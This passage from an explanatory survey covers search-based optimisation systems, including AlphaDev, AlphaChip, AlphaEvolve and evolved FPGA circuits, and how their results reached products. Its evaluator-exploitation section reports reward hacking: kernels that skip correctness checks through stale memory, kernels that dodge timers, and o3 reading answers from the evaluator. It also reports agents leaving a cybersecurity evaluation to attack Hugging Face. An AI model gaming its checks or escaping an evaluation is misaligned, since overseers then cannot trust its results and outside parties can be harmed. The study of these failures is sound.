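| MuZero for video | MuZero's | Trained on video clips | New design for encoder data | New actions, observations and score |

The search algorithm needed the fewest changes. AlphaTensor-Quantum uses the same selection formula as AlphaTensor, and that formula is nearly the same as AlphaZero's. Researchers had to do most of their work on the networks and the game. The weights sometimes worked on new examples of the same task, as in the test on random quantum circuits, but none of these projects reused weights from one kind of task on another.

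This record probably makes the method look more general than it is, because researchers seldom publish projects that fail completely. The failures here, such as the video team's first scoring method, come from projects that also had some success. There may be other tasks for which nobody found a workable set of moves, a good score or enough practice examples.

Researchers chose each new game for these systems. To move AlphaDev from sorting to decoding numbers, Mankowitz and colleagues chose the new task, supplied the test inputs and started the training. AlphaDev could not switch tasks itself because its actions were processor instructions.

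## Searches with wider interfaces: physical circuits and free-form code

In the 1990s, researchers in Britain began letting search algorithms design circuits on real hardware and scoring how the hardware behaved. The searches used no neural network or lookahead, but they found circuits that depended on stray electrical effects and radio signals, which nobody had included in the problem. Newer systems let a language model rewrite whole programs, and some of those programs have scored well by exploiting the code that scores them. A move in TensorGame can't do this, because it only subtracts one array of numbers from another.

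### A circuit without a clock

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex produced the best-known evolved circuit in 1996. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the experiment, which used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits software can reconfigure. The chip had 64 × 64 cells, and Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner. Each cell can combine signals from its four neighbors with a simple logical rule or pass them along. Configuring the 100 cells takes 1,800 bits, so there are about 10^542 possible configurations.

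The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson provided neither. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while the waves repeat every 0.1 or 1 milliseconds, at least 20,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

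He used a *genetic algorithm*, which keeps a population of candidates and breeds new ones from those that score well. It started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. For each new generation, the program copied the best string unchanged and produced the other 49 from high-scoring parents, often by splicing two together. It also flipped an average of 2.7 random bits in each of those 49. It loaded each string into the chip, played ten half-second tones in random order and measured the difference in average output voltage between the two frequencies. Each test took five seconds, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

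An earlier version of the score checked only whether the output voltage was high enough to count as a logical 1, and the search failed because small improvements didn't raise the score. Thompson also had to calibrate the measurement so that a circuit that copied its input would score zero, because otherwise the search got stuck on such circuits.

By about generation 4,100, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly. To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed their outputs at constant values one at a time and kept each change that did no harm. The working part of the circuit had only 32 cells, and several of them had no connected path to the output. Fixing one of these severely disrupted the circuit, even though no other cell used that cell's output. Thompson suggested that such cells influenced their neighbors through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

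The search could only set 1,800 bits, so its actions were as fixed as those in a board game. But each result came from a physical chip instead of a simulator, so anything in the chip that changed the output voltage could change the score. Designers of digital circuits treat each cell as a gate that outputs 0 or 1, although it is a group of transistors with continuously varying voltages. In a simulator of ideal gates, the unconnected cells would have had no effect, and Thompson's search could not have used them.

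The circuit worked properly only within the temperature range of about 10 °C to which it had been exposed during the search. When Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb, or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a cold evening, the output began to flicker for one of the two tones. He also loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip. The previous best circuit scored 7% lower there, but another was within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit could score well only if it worked on all of them.

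### The oscillator that picked up radio

Paul Layzell got a stranger result when he tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes his set-up, in which a genetic algorithm controlled a grid of programmable switches connecting ten transistors. The goal was to produce a steady 25 kHz signal without the capacitors that normally set an oscillator's timing.

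Random networks of transistors hardly ever oscillate, so a search that rewarded only oscillation would find almost nothing to reward at first. Layzell therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise, and added a bonus that grew as the frequency became steadier and closer to the target. The bonus applied only above 60 Hz, so that hum from the British mains, at 50 Hz, would not be counted as oscillation.

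Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal with a rapidly changing frequency. They were amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. Each test sampled the output for only two milliseconds, and the radio signals were stable enough over that time to earn a good score. The circuit board's metal tracks, attached to an open switch with very high electrical resistance, served as an aerial. Layzell had ruled out interference from the mains but had not thought of radio waves from the computers.

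Other circuits depended on equipment in the room. One used the oscilloscope as a path to ground and stopped working when somebody unplugged it. Some oscillated until somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Reloading these circuits started them again, but only if the program set the switches in the original order.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation can't produce a new kind of sensor in this way, because its programmer has to specify in advance everything the circuit could sense. A more detailed simulation might include radio waves and oscilloscopes, and in the oscilloscope case the circuit did work in simulation once the researchers added a resistor to represent the instrument. But they knew to add it only because they had already seen the physical circuit fail. The working oscillators didn't oscillate in simulation, even when it included all the stray capacitance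 the researchers expected.

AlphaDev's score could also include a physical measurement, the program's running time. But its search had much less freedom to exploit the hardware, because its simulator was exact and a separate test checked that each program sorted correctly.

### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses a similar evolutionary loop on program code. It changes the code with a language model instead of flipping bits at random. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues describe it in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) as a successor to FunSearch, a 2023 system that evolved single functions of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve can rewrite files of several hundred lines in any programming language, and it needs thousands of suggestions from its language models, compared with millions for FunSearch.

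A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a function called "evaluate" that returns one or more scores. The starting program can be very crude. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a program from its database to improve, along with several earlier programs as inspiration.
2. It puts their code and scores into a prompt, with instructions and any background material from the user.
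3. A language model proposes edits, each of which gives a passage to find and a passage to replace it with.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the evaluator on the new program.
5. It stores promising programs in the database for later rounds.

The original version of AlphaEvolve got most of its suggestions from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast Google model, and occasional better ones from the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro. The evaluator can start with easy tests and stop early if a program does badly. A single full evaluation can take around 100 hours of computing, spread over many machines.

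If the database kept only the highest scorers, the programs would soon all resemble each other. To keep them varied, AlphaEvolve borrows two standard methods. *Island models* evolve several populations separately, and *MAP-Elites* keeps the best program of each type. The types can depend on properties such as length or complexity, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to code for computing on encrypted data.

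AlphaEvolve tests each edit by running the edited program, as Thompson's search tested each circuit by loading it onto a chip. AlphaEvolve has no equivalent of the simulated moves in AlphaZero's tree. The language model may predict some of an edit's effects when writing it, but the search doesn't require this.

Inside the marked block, a program can use loops, random numbers, new functions or a completely different method. The code outside the block cannot be changed, according to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*. Users must also be able to score the results automatically, which excludes problems that need manual experiments.

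Setting up a problem well can be slow. Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says that most of the company's mathematics experiments took hours to set up. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, reports that they spent many months finding which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions. The two accounts are compatible if a first evaluator is quick to write but one that rewards the right thing takes much longer to find.

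### Forty-eight multiplications

Novikov and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve on matrix multiplication. AlphaTensor had not found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic with fewer than 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for multiplication algorithms, rather than writing an algorithm directly.

The starting program used a standard numerical method that guesses a set of simple tensors, measures how far their sum is from the multiplication tensor, and adjusts all the coefficients slightly to reduce the error. In 15 rounds of edits, AlphaEvolve changed the optimizer, added random noise to help the program escape poor solutions, and added a penalty that pulls coefficients towards whole numbers and halves. The evaluator ran each version from many random starting points and scored it on the lowest number of multiplications it reached and how often it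 reached that number. It also rounded the coefficients so that the final algorithm would be exact.

| Problem | Best known before | AlphaEvolve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 3 | 23 | 23 |
| 3 × 4 times 4 × 7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4 × 4 | 49 | 48 |
| 4 × 4 times 4 × 8 | 98 | 96 |
| 4 × 5 times 5 × 6 | 93 | 90 |
| 5 × 5 | 93 | 93 |

AlphaEvolve improved the multiplication counts for 14 matrix sizes, but not all of these are independent discoveries. For example, a program can multiply a 4 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 8 matrix as two 4 × 4 products, so the count of 96 for that size follows directly from the count of 48 for two 4 × 4 matrices.

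The 48-multiplication algorithm works on matrices divided into blocks, unlike Winograd's 1968 algorithm. It needs about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method when applied recursively five times to 1,024 × 1,024 matrices.

The original version uses complex numbers, which include the square root of −1. Multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three ordinary multiplications, so for matrices of ordinary numbers, 48 complex multiplications can be more work than Strassen's 49 ordinary ones.

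In June 2025, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic found a change of coordinates that removes the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's algorithm, leaving only whole numbers and fractions (*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*). To show why this might be possible, they started with Strassen's method, whose coefficients are all 0, 1 or −1, and changed its coordinates to get an equivalent method full of complex numbers. Their version of AlphaEvolve's algorithm still needs halves, so it doesn't work modulo 2.

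Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve the first method to find a 48-step algorithm for complex matrices, but Dumas and colleagues note an earlier announcement of a similar result. An important difference is that no change of coordinates can remove the complex numbers from the earlier algorithm.

In a follow-up, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) searched equivalent versions of the algorithm for one with smaller rounding errors. By one standard measure, the error bound of the new version grows with matrix width n as n^2.335, compared with n^2.628 for their first version. The new version needs slightly more operations. Strassen's method still has a slightly better error bound when inputs are measured by their largest entry, but the new algorithm was more accurate than the earlier fast methods in tests on random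 matrices.

The 48-step result may reflect both AlphaEvolve's freedom to write any program and an important choice people made about which numbers to allow. The starting program already used complex numbers, and the evaluator allowed halves, while AlphaTensor's list of coefficients included neither. Nobody has reported running AlphaTensor with a list that includes them.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer for about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. One improvement concerns the *kissing number*, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions.

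### Gains inside Google

Google reports using AlphaEvolve's programs in several parts of its own computing system. The launch announcement gives these results:

| Task | Reported gain |
| --- | --- |
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centers | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide |
| A matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini | 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
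| FlashAttention, a routine used in language models | Up to 32.5% faster |
| An arithmetic circuit for a TPU | Removed unnecessary bits |

In the second row, a large gain on a small piece of code produces a smaller gain in the whole system. If the figures are right, that code probably took about 5% of the training time.

The scheduling rule had been in use for over a year before the announcement. Google says it chose a rule written as readable code partly because engineers can understand it, debug it and predict its behavior. For the TPU circuit, AlphaEvolve edited the hardware description, and the new version had to pass checks that it still computed the same function. These checks are much stricter than AlphaChip's proxy cost, because a circuit that fails them is not used in the chip.

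A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the company was regularly using the system in designing its next TPUs. AlphaEvolve also found better rules for deciding which data to drop from a cache, a small, fast memory. The company says this took two days, compared with months of earlier human work. Changes to Spanner, Google's large database system, cut the extra data it writes to storage by 20%. Outside customers also report gains, including doubled training speed for one of the payment company Klarna's models.

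All these figures come from Google or its customers. The announcements don't give the number of failed projects, so they are better evidence that AlphaEvolve can produce useful code than of how often it does.

Groups outside Google have built similar systems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists three open-source ones: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. Another, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems, though the two systems weren't held to the same computing budget. The method therefore doesn't depend entirely on Google's models or code.

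### Programs that exploit the evaluator

Novikov and colleagues say that automatic evaluation lets AlphaEvolve avoid a language model's incorrect suggestions, but this works only if the evaluator detects them. Detection is difficult for graphics processor code because the evaluator has to check the output and measure very short running times, often in the same process as the program it is testing.

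In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write *kernels*, small programs for Nvidia's graphics processors. Sakana claimed that its kernels ran common machine-learning operations 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard software. Users who tested the kernels soon found that some of the results were wrong. One kernel with a claimed 150-fold speed-up was about three times slower than the standard version.

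Sakana published a correction saying that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check, as well as other loopholes in the benchmark's tasks. The company then strengthened its evaluator.

A kernel can pass a correctness test without computing anything if it is given memory that still holds the correct answer. Suppose the evaluator computes that answer first and then frees the memory that held it. If the kernel requests memory for its output and doesn't clear it, it may receive the same memory with the answer intact. It then passes the test in almost no time, and evolutionary search will favor it over a kernel that does the computation because it gets a better score.

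Timers have similar weaknesses. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, trained a language model by reinforcement learning to speed up the 250 tasks in KernelBench, a public set of kernel-writing problems. A graphics processor can run several queues of work at once, but the benchmark's timer measured only the main one. Of the model's 250 kernels, 82 moved their work to other queues, so the timer stopped before the work had finished. These kernels raised the apparent average speed-up to about 18 times. With the loophole closed, the reported average was about three times.

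The evaluation organization METR found similar behavior in general-purpose language models. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 had to make a program run faster. The model's code searched the running evaluator for the correct answer, which the evaluator had already computed, and returned it. The code also disabled a step the timer needed to measure the running time correctly.

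METR found that o3 exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) on a set of AI research engineering tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) on a broader set of software tasks. METR suggests the difference arose because models could see the whole scoring function in the first set. The two sets also contain different kinds of tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the scoring function.

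In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI agents left a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and concluded, in findings published that August, that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers.

### What changed besides the interface

AlphaEvolve and the kernel-writing systems have wider interfaces than AlphaTensor, but they were also trained differently. AlphaTensor learned from artificial tensors and its own games, while the language models in these systems learned from a huge amount of human text and code, including numerical methods, programming tricks and probably descriptions of how benchmarks work. If one of them finds a loophole that AlphaTensor would never have found, the cause could be the wider interface, the model's knowledge or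 both.

Knowledge matters to AlphaEvolve's results. Novikov and colleagues report that the system did better with stronger language models when the rest of the loop stayed the same. Random edits would probably do much worse with the same freedom, since AlphaDev-S failed when it started from an empty program, even with a small set of instructions.

Evolved circuits avoid most of this problem. The genetic algorithms had no prior knowledge of electronics, no training and no model of the laboratory, so what they could exploit depended on the hardware and the score. Thompson's search used electrical effects between unconnected cells, and Layzell's used radio waves, because both changed a measured voltage. A search can therefore exploit something its designers left out without being sophisticated or representing anything outside its task.

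No experiment has yet made the same comparison for language models, one that keeps the model and task fixed and changes only what the model's programs can access. Kernel writing would suit such a test. Researchers could run one model on the same kernels twice, once with the evaluator in the same process as the generated code and once with the correct answers and the timer on a separate machine, and count the exploits in each run.

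## How the results reached shipped products

AlphaDev's sorting code is in a standard C++ library, and Google has built several chips with AlphaChip's layouts. AlphaDev only writes the instructions and AlphaChip only places the macros, so people did the remaining work of getting the results into products, with help from ordinary software. AlphaTensor's algorithms don't seem to have reached a product.

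### From assembly code to C++

The C++ library libc++ has to work on many kinds of processor, so it could not use AlphaDev's x86 instructions directly. DeepMind's engineers worked backwards from the programs for sorting three, four and five items to equivalent C++ code. For five items, they chose a program with 43 instructions over AlphaDev's shortest, which has 42. According to Mankowitz and colleagues, the longer program led to more efficient C++.

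| Step | Who or what did it |
| --- | --- |
| Last instruction of the assembly program | AlphaDev |
| Choice of program and translation into C++ | DeepMind engineers |
| Speed tests | DeepMind engineers, using libc++'s own benchmarks |
| Review and addition to the library | libc++ developers |
| Translation back into processor instructions | The compiler of each programmer who uses the library |

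The C++ code combines ordinary compare-and-swap steps with AlphaDev's swap move, which replaces two of them. In the LLVM Project's source file for libc++, the three-item sort is one ordinary step followed by one swap move, and the five-item sort uses three of each. Those three swap moves save three instructions, which brings the five-item sort to 43, down from 46 in the human version. The four-item sort is a plain sorting network of five ordinary steps. The variable sorts, arguably AlphaDev's most original programs, did not go into the library.

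### The review

Marco Gelmi, one of AlphaDev's designers, submitted the code on January 24, 2022, under the title *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (Gelmi, 2022). "Branchless" means without jumps. He wrote in the description that reinforcement learning had generated the functions.

The first version applied only to whole numbers. Klauser (2022), a libc++ developer, guessed that the new code worked by making the compiler produce conditional moves, and noted poor results for lists of four. O'Dwyer (2022) replied that more speed on long lists would be worth losing some on such short ones, though he had only glanced at the code. The benchmarks DeepMind later published show large gains for four items, so either the code or the test must have changed.

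Klauser also asked why the code excluded other types of data. Gelmi extended it to floating-point numbers, which can have fractional parts. He then tried a slightly more complex type, whole numbers that may be missing. The code sorted these no faster on an Intel processor, and on an ARM processor it took 14% longer to sort lists of four. Gelmi thought the compiler had stopped producing conditional moves. Compilers translate the same C++ code into instructions in different ways, so AlphaDev's exact instructions may not appear in any program.

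The reviewers' biggest concern was the *comparator*, the function that decides which of two items comes first. Branchless code always makes the same number of comparisons, three for three items and nine for five. The library's branching code can stop early and averages about 2.7 and 7.7 on random lists without ties. The extra comparisons hardly matter when each one is a single instruction. But some programs sort a list of record numbers by looking up each record, which makes comparisons slow. Gelmi was "pretty certain" that the branchless version would be slower for these programs.

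Dionne (2022), another libc++ developer, asked for more tests and suggested using the new code only with simple comparators. The library now uses the branchless routines only for plain numbers stored next to each other in memory, and only when the program sorts them by "less than" or "greater than". Klauser added the patch to the library on April 8, 2022, 14 months before the *Nature* paper came out.

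### Where the speed came from

Mankowitz and colleagues report that the new routines cut sorting time by up to 70% for lists of five items and by about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000. The supplement gives results for three types of number on three processors. The table shows the reduction in sorting time for 32-bit whole numbers.

| Items in the list | Intel Skylake | ARMv8 | AMD Zen 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
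| 3 | 55% | 51% | 60% |
| 4 | 64% | 58% | 70% |
| 5 | 71% | 61% | 70% |
| 16 | 9.1% | 4.6% | 2.7% |
| 1,024 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| 262,144 | 1.0% | 1.7% | No clear change |

Across all nine combinations of number type and processor, sorting 262,144 items ranged from 2.8% faster to 1.2% slower, and was about 1% faster on average. The 1.2% slowdown was for floating-point numbers on the Intel processor, where sorting 16 items also took 2% longer.

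The 70% figure compares AlphaDev's code with the old libc++ routines, a weaker baseline than the sorting networks it had to beat in AssemblyGame. Those routines used jumps, so the patch both removed the jumps and added the swap move. Mankowitz and colleagues credit both changes, but their own tables suggest that nearly all the gain on short lists came from removing the jumps. Lists of four, whose routine has no swap move, took 57 to 75% less time to sort, compared with 49 to 67% less for lists of three, whose routine has one. ARM processors, which never needed the copy that the swap move removes, still sorted three items in about half the time.

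The programmer zeux (2023), in *On Nature paper about sorting algorithms*, tested the swap move by itself on an AMD Ryzen processor. The test ran the last two steps of the three-item sort a billion times, with and without the copy. Both took the same number of clock cycles in three versions of the test. These results come from only one processor, and the shorter code might still help in a large program that is short of instruction cache.

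A programmer could probably have got most of this speed-up by putting an ordinary sorting network into libc++, but nobody had done so. According to Mankowitz and colleagues, the patch was the first change to these routines in over a decade.

### What happened to the code afterwards

A May 2026 copy of the library still contains the routines, but developers have reworked the code around them. According to the LLVM Project's *History log of /llvm-project/libcxx/include/__algorithm/sort.h*, Klauser simplified the sorting code in August 2024. Dionne undid the change in September because it had made some sorting slower. Klauser restored it in October, arguing that it was worthwhile overall because it also fixed an earlier slowdown on larger inputs. The slowdown he accepted affected small inputs, which AlphaDev's routines were meant to sort faster. DeepMind's benchmarks may therefore no longer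 describe the library accurately.

The log also shows why changes to a sorting function get so much scrutiny. The developers withdrew a different optimization from the LLVM 16 release because it could make programs with inconsistent comparators read memory outside the list.

### The hashing routine

DeepMind also applied AlphaDev to a widely used hashing function. Mankowitz and Michi report that it found a routine 30% faster for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes. The routine went into Google's Abseil library in 2023, and DeepMind estimated that programs were using it trillions of times a day.

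The evidence for hashing is thinner than for sorting. The announcement has no benchmark tables, so DeepMind's own statements are the only support for both the 30% and the usage estimate. DeepMind also thanks two engineers, Mikita Sazanovich and Danila Kutenin, for contributions to the hashing algorithm, but doesn't explain which parts were theirs.

### AlphaChip in Google's chips

At *tape-out*, chip designers send a finished design to be manufactured. Goldie and colleagues list the following uses of AlphaChip. Each layout covers one block of a chip, and the date for Axion is when Google adopted the layouts.

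| Date | Chip | AlphaChip layouts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2020 | TPU v5e | 10 |
| September 2021 | TPU v5p | 15 |
| October 2022 | Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU | 25 |
| March 2024 | Axion, a general-purpose data-center processor | 7 |

AlphaChip's developers also say that Google has used it in other hardware that they can't yet disclose. They say that in each new TPU generation, AlphaChip laid out a larger share of the blocks and beat human designers by a wider margin. DeepMind measures that margin as the average reduction in wirelength compared with the TPU team's own layouts. If the average covers only the blocks where engineers chose AlphaChip's layout, it will be higher than the average over all blocks.

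Goldie and colleagues say they had to work for a long time to win the TPU engineers' trust, even after AlphaChip was scoring better than human experts. They use this to answer Igor Markov, who suggested that Google might have put inferior layouts into its chips to support its own research. They also argue that the TPU, a multi-billion-dollar project, matters far more to Google than a paper does. This is a reasonable argument that the layouts were good enough to manufacture, but it doesn't show that they were better than what the best rival software would have produced, which is the question in the dispute with Cheng and colleagues.

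Google's production method has also changed since the *Nature* paper. The original used rough component positions from an earlier design step to even out its clusters of standard cells, and Cheng and colleagues had found that such positions affected the result. When Goldie and colleagues tried one sixth-generation TPU block without them, wirelength fell by 0.8% and the total lateness of the signals rose by 5%. They judged that quality had not suffered, and Google no longer evens out clusters this way in production.

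The best-known user of AlphaChip outside Google is the chip company MediaTek. According to DeepMind's 2024 announcement, MediaTek extended AlphaChip to speed up development of its most advanced chips while improving their power, performance and area. The announcement doesn't name any MediaTek chip or include measurements. MediaTek says there that it combined the technique with "the industry's best practices", so AlphaChip's own contribution is hard to separate.

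Google reported all the block counts and wirelength savings. Customers can rent TPUs through Google Cloud and measure their speed, but nobody outside the company can compare a TPU with the same chip laid out by another method.

### Why AlphaTensor's algorithms are not in general use

DeepMind reported in 2022 that AlphaTensor had found algorithms that multiplied matrices faster on two processors. Alhussein Fawzi, who led the work, called this a proof of concept and told Communications of the ACM that it "isn't the same as embedding these algorithms on real world systems". The faster multiplication routine that Google reports using to train Gemini came from AlphaEvolve, not AlphaTensor.

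The obstacles are older than AlphaTensor. Most software for multiplying *dense* matrices, which have few zeros, doesn't use Strassen's 1969 method either. One reason is that Strassen's method needs more additions. For two N × N matrices, the standard method takes 2N³ − N² operations if additions and multiplications count equally. One round of Strassen's method takes 7N³/4 + 11N²/4, which is lower only when N is above 15.

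Memory raises the threshold further. When a processor multiplies two 4,096 × 4,096 blocks, it uses each number 4,096 times, so it can do many calculations with each number it loads. When it adds two blocks, it uses each number only once, loading two numbers and storing a third for each addition, so it can easily spend more time moving data than calculating. The program also needs memory for the intermediate sums and products.

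Rounding is another problem. Suppose every entry of A is 1, b1 and b3 are also 1, and b4 is 100,000,000. The top-left entry of the product is a1b1 + a2b3 = 2. Strassen's method computes it as

(a1 + a4)(b1 + b4) + a4(b3 − b1) − (a1 + a2)b4 + (a2 − a4)(b3 + b4)

In exact arithmetic, this is 200,000,002 + 0 − 200,000,000 + 0 = 2. But a computer that keeps about seven digits rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000, so the first product is 200,000,000 and the answer becomes 0. The school method doesn't use b4 to compute this entry. Errors are usually much smaller when the entries have similar sizes, so fast methods can still be useful for some data. AlphaTensor's 47-step method has no rounding error, but it works only modulo 2, so it can't be used for graphics or neural networks.

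Tammy Kolda, a mathematical consultant, raised a different objection in the same article, calling AlphaTensor "a messy way to get to an algorithm that you can't actually verify". That may be true of the neural network, but anyone can check the algorithms it finds. Grey Ballard of Wake Forest University was more hopeful about practical use, because small savings add up in a neural network with many layers. Fawzi said significant gains would require much larger tensors, which would make the search even harder. He suggested combining machine learning with traditional mathematical techniques.

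### What came back from the products

Millions of developers have access to AlphaDev's routines, but this didn't change what AlphaDev could do or observe. When sorting in libc++ slowed down on some inputs in 2024, libc++ developers found the problem and edited the C++ themselves. There is no evidence in the log that anyone ran AlphaDev again.

DeepMind says it pre-trains AlphaChip on chip blocks from earlier TPU generations, so some product data goes back into training. Engineers choose the blocks, and training on them changes AlphaChip's weights but not the actions it can take.

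AlphaChip's training blocks are circuit designs, not data about how finished chips perform. In the published method, the reward comes only from proxy cost. If a poor layout made a TPU run hot in a data center, the fault would affect AlphaChip's later layouts only if an engineer changed the reward or the training blocks.

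## Arguments over where the narrowness lay

There are at least four possible explanations for why AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaChip did nothing outside their tasks. The interface may have given them no way to act elsewhere. The planner may have had no information about anything else. People may have done the part of the work that needed general intelligence before the search began. Or the objective may have rewarded only results within a single game. All four could be true of the same system, but they lead to different predictions about what changing the system would do, and writers on AI risk rely on different explanations.

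### The interface

Mathematicians describe a game like TensorGame as a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule for which state follows each action, a reward r for each step, and a maximum number of steps T. A policy π gives each state a set of probabilities for the actions in A. Its value is the expected total reward,

J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

and an optimal policy is one with the highest possible J.

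A policy assigns probabilities only to the actions in A, so no amount of training or computing power will let it choose an action outside A. It also can't respond to anything missing from the state. If the state doesn't record whether somebody is watching, the policy will act the same whether or not somebody is. Two policies that earn the same rewards score equally under J, even if their other effects on the world differ.

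In TensorGame, the only action a player can take is to subtract an array of numbers. For 2 × 2 matrices, a player with unlimited intelligence would reduce the starting array to zero in seven moves, and the game would end.

An action can change things that the reward doesn't measure. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) worked out when a system gains by controlling something. They draw a decision problem as a *causal influence diagram*, with arrows showing which variables directly affect which others. Every variable except the decision has a formula that computes its value from the variables pointing to it and some independent randomness. Choosing a policy gives the decision its formula. Their results cover problems with one decision, which can be the choice of a whole policy for a Markov decision process.

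One of their examples is a program that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. Suppose the best policy shows a polarizing post, which agitates the user and gets an average of 8 clicks. Now imagine the same post shown to the same user, but with the opinions the user would have had after a calmer post, and suppose this gets only 5 clicks. The difference means that the post earns some of its clicks by changing the user's opinions. Everitt and colleagues then say that the system has an *instrumental control incentive* on those opinions. Formally, there is such an incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy,

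E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

Here U is the total reward, o is what the system observes, and U(X_d) is the reward if X alone took the value that some decision d would have given it.

They proved that a diagram allows this incentive only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision to X and from X to the reward. An earlier paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), explains the first condition: incentives are supposed to predict behavior, so they should cover only what a system can influence. The program might get more clicks if it could choose the opinions users start with, but its posts come too late to affect them. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) explains the second condition, noting that an agent never gains by changing a variable that has no path to its reward. Designers can use this to remove an incentive.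 If the program is rewarded for the clicks predicted from a user's original opinions, it gains nothing by changing that user's opinions.

The same analysis works for AlphaChip:

macro positions → crowding of the wires → proxy cost

macro positions → temperature of the finished chip

The second chain never reaches the reward, so AlphaChip has no incentive to control the temperature, even though its layouts affect it. Everitt and colleagues point out that their definition doesn't cover side effects like this, so engineers have to check the temperature separately.

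AlphaDev's timed version has a longer chain, from the program to the processor's state to the measured time to the reward. The diagram therefore allows an incentive on anything in the processor that a program can change and that affects the timing. This means only that some set of formulas would create the incentive, and a real processor might not create it.

The main problem with using these arguments for safety is that people draw the diagram and list the actions, and they may get either wrong. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to know the causal relationships, though many follow from a system's design. In Layzell's experiments with evolved oscillators, nobody would have drawn an arrow from the laboratory's computers to the score. The number of actions is also a poor guide to what they can do. TensorGame for 4 × 4 matrices has about 10^33 moves, all of them subtractions,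 while the hundred or so keys on a keyboard can be used to do almost anything a computer can do.

People can also carry out what a system proposes. In a transcribed online conversation from September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested that solving intellectual problems might be safer than "achieving outcomes in the world". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that "every AI output effectuates outcomes in the world". *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* reports a related view, that the danger comes more from "the actual raw difficulty of the search" than from the AI that acts. On this view, a system that only writes plans for people to follow could also be dangerous.

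AlphaDev could not install software, but its sorting routine reached millions of developers because people added it to a library. This caused little concern because people could check a three-item sort completely. No one could check a long plan for reorganizing a company that thoroughly, even if the system that wrote it could only print text.

### The planner's knowledge

Perhaps AlphaTensor would have kept to matrix multiplication even with a wider interface, because its simulator and weights contained nothing else. One way to test this is to imagine giving it an extra move that sends a message over a computer network.

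The search needs the state that follows a message, but the simulator can only subtract tensors. The programmer might add a rule that sending a message uses up a move and leaves the board unchanged. If the player can clear the board in seven moves, doing so scores −7, while sending a message first scores −8. The search will therefore avoid the message, and training will push its probability toward zero. This would happen even if a mathematician were ready to reply with a better algorithm, because the simulator doesn't include replies.

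The program couldn't solve this by sending real messages during the search, because it has to restore the earlier state after each simulation, which it can do with a tensor but not with a sent message. Adding the action therefore changes little unless someone also adds a model of its effects.

The best objection is that a system can learn from real scores without such a model. Suppose the message reaches the computer that keeps score and adds 50 points. AlphaTensor's value network learns from final scores, and it receives the last few moves as well as the board. If some training games included the message, the network could learn that boards reached soon after a message tend to lead to high scores. The search might then favor the message, even though the message was still useless in the simulator. A system trained with PPO, like AlphaChip, wouldn't need the simulator to predict anything,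 because PPO would make the message more likely after a good score followed it.

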